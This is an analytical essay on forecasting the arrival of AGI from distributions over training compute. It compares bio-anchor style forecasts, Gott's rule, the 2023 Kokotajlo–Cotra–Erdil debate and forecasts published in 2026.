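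The table shows the same calculation from other starting years alongside Gott's rule, which predicts that a search will go on for about as long as it has already lasted. The 1956 figure is the amount of computation a dollar bought that year.

| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | OOMs left below 10^41 | Chance in the next seven OOMs, even spread | Chance in the next seven OOMs, Gott's rule from 1956 |
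|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 10^5.8 | 35.2 | 20% | 100% |
| 2012 | 5×10^17 | 23.3 | 30% | 37% |
| 2020 | 3×10^23 | 17.5 | 40% | 28% |
| 2025 | 5×10^26 | 14.3 | 49% | 25% |

This answers Carlsmith's question. Someone who adopted the even spread in 1956 would have put 17% on each millionfold increase in compute and 59% on AGI arriving by now. For someone who adopted it in 2012, the figures would have been 26% and 39%. Neither miss is strong evidence against the even spread. Suppose someone in 2012 gave equal weight to the even spread and to a sceptical view on which AGI had only a 10% chance of arriving over the nine OOMs since 2012. After seeing no AGI, they should still give the even spread a weight of 41%.

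The 39% also depends on knowing how fast compute would grow. A forecaster in 2012 who extrapolated the pre-2010 rate would have expected compute to grow by two or three OOMs by 2025 and put the chance of AGI at 7% to 12%. That forecast would have looked good in hindsight, but only because two errors cancelled out. Compute grew far faster than the forecaster expected, and the extra compute did not produce AGI.

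The result also depends on where the range starts. Cotra gave almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP. A forecaster who had done the same in 2012 would have spread probability over 18 OOMs, of which developers have since crossed 3.7, or 21%. Kokotajlo argued that the range from about 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP was unusually likely to contain exciting developments, because it is close to the computation of a human lifetime. The range did contain exciting developments, the large language models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Grok 4 has passed the top of the range, so a forecast of AGI itself within it would have been wrong. Kokotajlo also made a version of the claim about networks with 10^14 to 10^16 connections, about as many as a brain has, but the largest language models of 2023 probably had at most 10^12.

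If better algorithms count as extra compute, the argument implies that AGI is certain by about 2033, which nobody should believe. The compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved about every nine months over the decade to 2022, which is 0.4 OOM a year. Thirteen years at that rate add about five OOMs of effective compute, so developers would have crossed 14 of the 23 OOMs by 2025. The remaining nine would take less than eight years at the current 1.2 OOMs a year. But more efficient image recognition does not reduce the compute needed to simulate evolution, so 10^41 is no longer a ceiling once the scale counts effective compute.

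### Learning from failure

In the table's last two columns, each failure raises the chance under an even spread, because fewer OOMs remain below the ceiling, but lowers it under Gott's rule, because each failure is a sign that the search will be long. The two chances were equal, at about 33%, around 2015, when the largest training runs used about 10^20 FLOP. By then, developers had crossed about 14 OOMs since 1956 and had 21 left below the ceiling.

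The compute argument assumes a ceiling on AGI's compute requirement, which is like assuming that lost keys are somewhere in the house. Someone who is sure of that becomes more hopeful with every room they search without finding them, because fewer rooms remain, but someone who might have left the keys on a train becomes less hopeful.

Erdil's experience shows how that claim could fail. He first thought that the computation done by evolution was a solid upper limit on AGI's compute requirement, then noticed that this ignored a selection effect. People can only ask how much computation evolution needed on a planet where it succeeded. If evolution fails on most planets, the computation it typically needs could be far higher than Earth's history suggests. Erdil concluded that correcting for this made little difference, but he took having missed it at first as a reason to trust his own reasoning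 less.

A forecaster can allow for this doubt by setting aside some probability that no reachable amount of compute is enough. If that share was 20% in 2012, it grows to 29% by 2025, while the chance of AGI within the next seven OOMs rises from 24% to 35%. For a forecaster who was split evenly in 2012 between the even spread and Gott's rule, the chance rises only from 34% to 37%. Some rise is therefore reasonable for anyone who finds the ceiling credible, but nine OOMs without AGI are weak evidence about the next seven.

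### What visible progress counts for

The forecaster has also seen fourteen years of progress since AlexNet. How this should change the forecast depends on how much more or less likely that progress was if the requirement lies within the next seven OOMs than if it lies further away. The even spread's 49% chance rises to 66% if the progress was twice as likely, and falls to 32% if it was half as likely.

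Cotra said that a forecaster could once have been evenly divided between expecting AI to become more interesting as computing power grew and expecting it to stay dull until somebody had a deep insight. She thought that what has happened since should move that forecaster a long way toward the first view. Erdil accepted this, but said he would expect more compute to make AI more interesting even in worlds where scaling never leads to AGI. He therefore saw the progress as strong evidence that compute matters, but much weaker evidence about how much of it AGI needs.

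Progress on particular abilities has been hard to interpret too. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Carlsmith cited DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a large language model. The paper reported that bigger models did little better at mathematics and logical reasoning, and said that scale alone was unlikely to produce breakthroughs there. Models have since improved enormously at mathematics, but much of the gain came from training on problems with checkable answers and from letting models reason for longer. The obstacle was temporary, which favours early dates for AGI, but removing it took new methods, which counts against inferring dates directly from the growth of training runs.

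One defender of Cotra's 2020 report thought its weakest point was that people can simply look at current AI systems and judge that they are not far from transformative. He thought its second-weakest point was that people can look at the same systems and judge that they are probably not close.

### Forecasts that start from a compute distribution

Several published forecasts follow the compute argument's approach, yet they disagree widely. Two from 2023 put the chance of reaching their milestones by 2043 at 0.4% and 47%, though they define the milestone differently. Cotra's 2020 forecast comes closest to spreading probability evenly over OOMs of compute. The blogger nostalgebraist tested how this forecast depended on hardware. It gave a 34% chance of TAI by 2100 if computers never improved, 52% if they improved about 900-fold, and 78% if they improved by another factor of ten thousand. He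 found the 34% absurd. A defender of Cotra's report pointed out that the chance rises by about six percentage points per OOM, as we should expect when the probability covers some 20 OOMs.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. In her original report, the median compute requirement was about 3.5 orders of magnitude lower for networks that learn from short tasks than for networks that need hours of experience per example.

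In Davidson's model of AI takeoff, AI speeds up research before AGI arrives. His *Takeoff speeds report* counts AI as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year, so the delay between AI being able to do a task and organisations using it for that task is short by definition. With one set of aggressive inputs, including a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, the model gives about a 28% chance of TAI before 2030 and a median date of late 2033 for full automation.

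Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, published a forecast in 2023 with a median requirement only one OOM higher, about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and a standard deviation of about three OOMs. He defined TAI as AI that causes either a 30% jump in world output or energy use within a year, or a collapse of the human population below one billion. He gave this a 2% chance before 2030.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied a broad distribution to the compute needed to *run* an AI rather than to train it. They thought there was an 80% chance that the compute needed to run AGI would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Even so, they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%.

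| Forecast | Median requirement | Spread | Growth assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | about 10^35 FLOP to train | about 5% per OOM over some 20 OOMs | about 0.4 OOM a year after 2025, including algorithms | 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | lower, with more weight on short tasks | still broad | much faster once AI can do research engineering | 15% by 2030, 60% by 2050 |
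| Davidson's model, aggressive inputs | 10^31 FLOP to train | a range of values drawn at random | speeds up as AI does more of the research | 28% by 2030 |
| Barnett, 2023 | 10^32 FLOP to train | standard deviation of 3 OOMs | past trends, then a slowdown before 2030, plus delays | 2% by 2030, later 18%; 47% by 2043 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second to run | 80% within 4 OOMs either way | at most 2 OOMs cheaper hardware in 15 years | 0.4% by 2043 |

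### Why similar breadth gives such different answers

Part of the difference comes from where the distributions are centred. Cotra's 2020 median is about 9.7 OOMs above GPT-4, and Barnett's is about 6.7. A bell curve centred on Cotra's median with a standard deviation of 5 OOMs gives a 28% chance that seven OOMs beyond GPT-4 would be enough for AGI, while Barnett's curve gives 53%.

Barnett's forecast for 2030 was nevertheless much lower than hers, because he did not base the date on compute alone. He put about 15% on the requirement being at most 10^29 FLOP, which raw training compute would reach around 2028 if the trend at the time continued. He lowered this to 2% to allow for regulation, war, errors in the model, slow progress in robotics, and the year or more he thought it would take to get from a trained system to explosive growth. A commenter objected that a forecaster should give at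 least a 20% chance to no significant delay if AI advances that quickly. Multiplying the 28% from Davidson's model by 20% gives nearly 6%. The commenter added that doubt about the model should raise a figure as low as 2%. Barnett agreed that 3% to 6% would have been better. He later raised the figure on his published curve to 18%, although he considered the earliest part of the curve unrealistically high and attributed this to the drawing tool.

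Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, whereas Cotra and Davidson use 10^15. They required an AGI to do a person's work for less than $25 an hour. They estimated that hardware in 2023 was about five OOMs too expensive for that, and expected it to improve by at most two OOMs. An AGI could therefore meet the requirement only if it needed a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. If 80% of a bell curve lies within four OOMs of its centre, its standard deviation is 3.1 OOMs, and about 17% of it lies three or more OOMs below the centre, close to the 16% they calculated.

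Davidson's figures lead to the opposite result. A chip that performs 10^14 FLOP per second rented for about $1 an hour, so matching a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second would cost about $10 an hour, which is already under the limit. With the same spread and the same hardware progress, the chance that AGI would be affordable rises from 17% to 78%, because the distribution is centered lower relative to what people can afford.

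Even 78% would raise their final estimate only to about 2%, because cost is just one of ten conditions that must all hold.

| Group of conditions in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Their probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms; learning faster than people do | 60%, 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots; enough chips and power | 60%, 46% | 28% |
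| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 38% |

They concede that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they think they accounted for parallel routes and made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. Their demanding milestone, which requires robots and worldwide deployment at human cost, matters more for the compute argument. If we keep only their two software conditions and the cost condition, the chance is about 4% with their estimate of the brain and 19% with Davidson's.

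Changing the inputs to a single model can have just as large an effect. One forecaster replaced each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own best guess and remembered getting a median of about 2030, twenty years earlier than hers.

### Four, thirteen and forty years

The 2023 debate is the clearest record of why forecasters who take compute seriously disagree. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

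Kokotajlo's distribution over training compute was centred a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He cared less about comparisons with the brain, and he thought that a lot of training on short tasks plus a little on long ones would be enough. For example, he suggested 100 trillion short examples and at most 100 million tasks of a million seconds each (about twelve days). The long tasks add up to at most 10^14 seconds, so if a short example lasts about a second, they at most double the training compute. As he recalled it, Cotra's medium-horizon case had trillions of examples, each lasting 10,000 to a million seconds.

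They also disagreed about whether AGI would arrive while companies could still scale up just by buying more of the available chips. Cotra thought this phase would last three or four years, until a training run cost tens of billions of dollars, and she put the chance of AGI by then at 25%. Kokotajlo thought it was more likely than not. To move from 25% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is three times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Cotra remarked that a single consideration can easily produce a difference of this size, and that such a difference is hard to argue about.

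Kokotajlo disagreed with the other two about how to allow for Hofstadter's law, the joke that things always take longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would multiply a forecast by some factor. Kokotajlo would add about three years, because he thinks the law describes people's plans and not measured trends such as Moore's law, whose slope nobody halves to allow for delays. The choice matters a lot to the compute argument. If the probability is spread evenly over 20 OOMs and developers cross seven in a decade, the chance of AGI in that decade is 35%. A constant three-year delay lowers it only to 32%. The 2.1 OOMs that developers crossed in the last three years could still turn out to be enough, so the decade still covers seven OOMs, but out of 22.1 instead of 20. Doubling every waiting time halves the crossing rate, which lowers the chance to 17.5%.

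Erdil forecast a late date mainly because he doubted the whole framework. He gave a 50% chance that, thirty years later, he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. He said he would more or less agree with Cotra if he were certain that it had. In the other half of cases he saw no clear path to AGI, so he gave a one-in-three chance that the milestone was more than 75 years away and a one-in-five chance that it was more than 175. He said that uncertainty alone does not make a forecast late, and that he chose a long timescale because people have no concrete plan for building AGI without scaling. Cotra thought the compute framework deserved more than 50%, since it covers everything from agents built on language models to a simulation of evolution.

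All three thought that the ability to do tasks far from one's training would be especially revealing. Humans can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah, whereas AI systems do poorly on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Erdil said he would move substantially toward Cotra's view if a system trained on other kinds of video game learned to play a first-person shooter decently in about an hour. Cotra did not expect such transfer soon, but thought AI could speed up AI research without it, because companies would train AI systems directly on that work.

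Kokotajlo then wrote a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in late 2026. Each of them said how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if events had matched the scenario up to a given stage.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the debate | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a larger model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular agent that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
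| Early 2025: decent at board games and some video games on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: learns from millions of users and doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: does nearly all of its company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil would have stayed at 30% or below until the last stage, when he would have thought AGI had practically arrived. Cotra's probability rose steadily, because she found every stage plausible and was mainly unsure whether it would take more scale or work than Kokotajlo allowed.

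By early 2025, AI revenue was growing faster than Erdil had expected. He had guessed that an AI company might earn about $30 billion a year in ten years' time, and one commenter calculated that OpenAI was on course to do so in three. Cotra said that AI agents were completing benchmark tasks almost twice as fast as she had forecast, although she still did not have one that could book her flights. She shortened her forecast substantially. Erdil cut his from 40 years to 30, but no further, because AI's progress at staying coherent over long tasks had been close to the trend he expected.

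Kokotajlo and Erdil also found a disagreement they could bet on. Kokotajlo, who does not write code, expected AI to be able to carry out most of his machine-learning experiments for him within four years of the debate, by late 2027. Erdil thought this would probably not happen within fifteen years.

### Forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo now works with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's model still estimates how much effective compute this takes and when developers will have it, but it bases the requirement on present trends instead of biology.

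The group's favourite trend is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A controlled study by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported 4 in a survey. Starting from 4 moves the date to autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. A method based on broad uncertainty over 20 orders of magnitude of compute would not produce a range this narrow.

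Two other methods, which extrapolate time horizons and company revenue, gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be, because all three feed the same model of effective compute and he chose the inputs for each. The group admits that it might have been unconsciously biased toward its existing views. It also estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold coding speedup suggests that events are about a year behind the 2023 scenario as well.

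Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, found the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%, with 80% by January 2035. At 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year, developers cross about four OOMs between August 2026 and January 2030. If probability is spread evenly over the remaining range, those four OOMs get 60% only if the range is less than seven OOMs wide. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and their milestone covers coding, not all cognitive work. The group also writes that treating training compute as the only determinant of ability is increasingly questionable.

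Forecasts that pool many people's judgment do not start from a stated distribution over FLOP, although individual forecasters may use one. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. The survey set a high bar, requiring AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

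*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a current debate that ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, in which only people who expect today's methods to fail give later dates. The expert panel does not fit this description well. Half of its 80% falls before 2050, which gives about a 40% chance of AGI by then, a little below the 47% that Cotra gave TAI in 2020.
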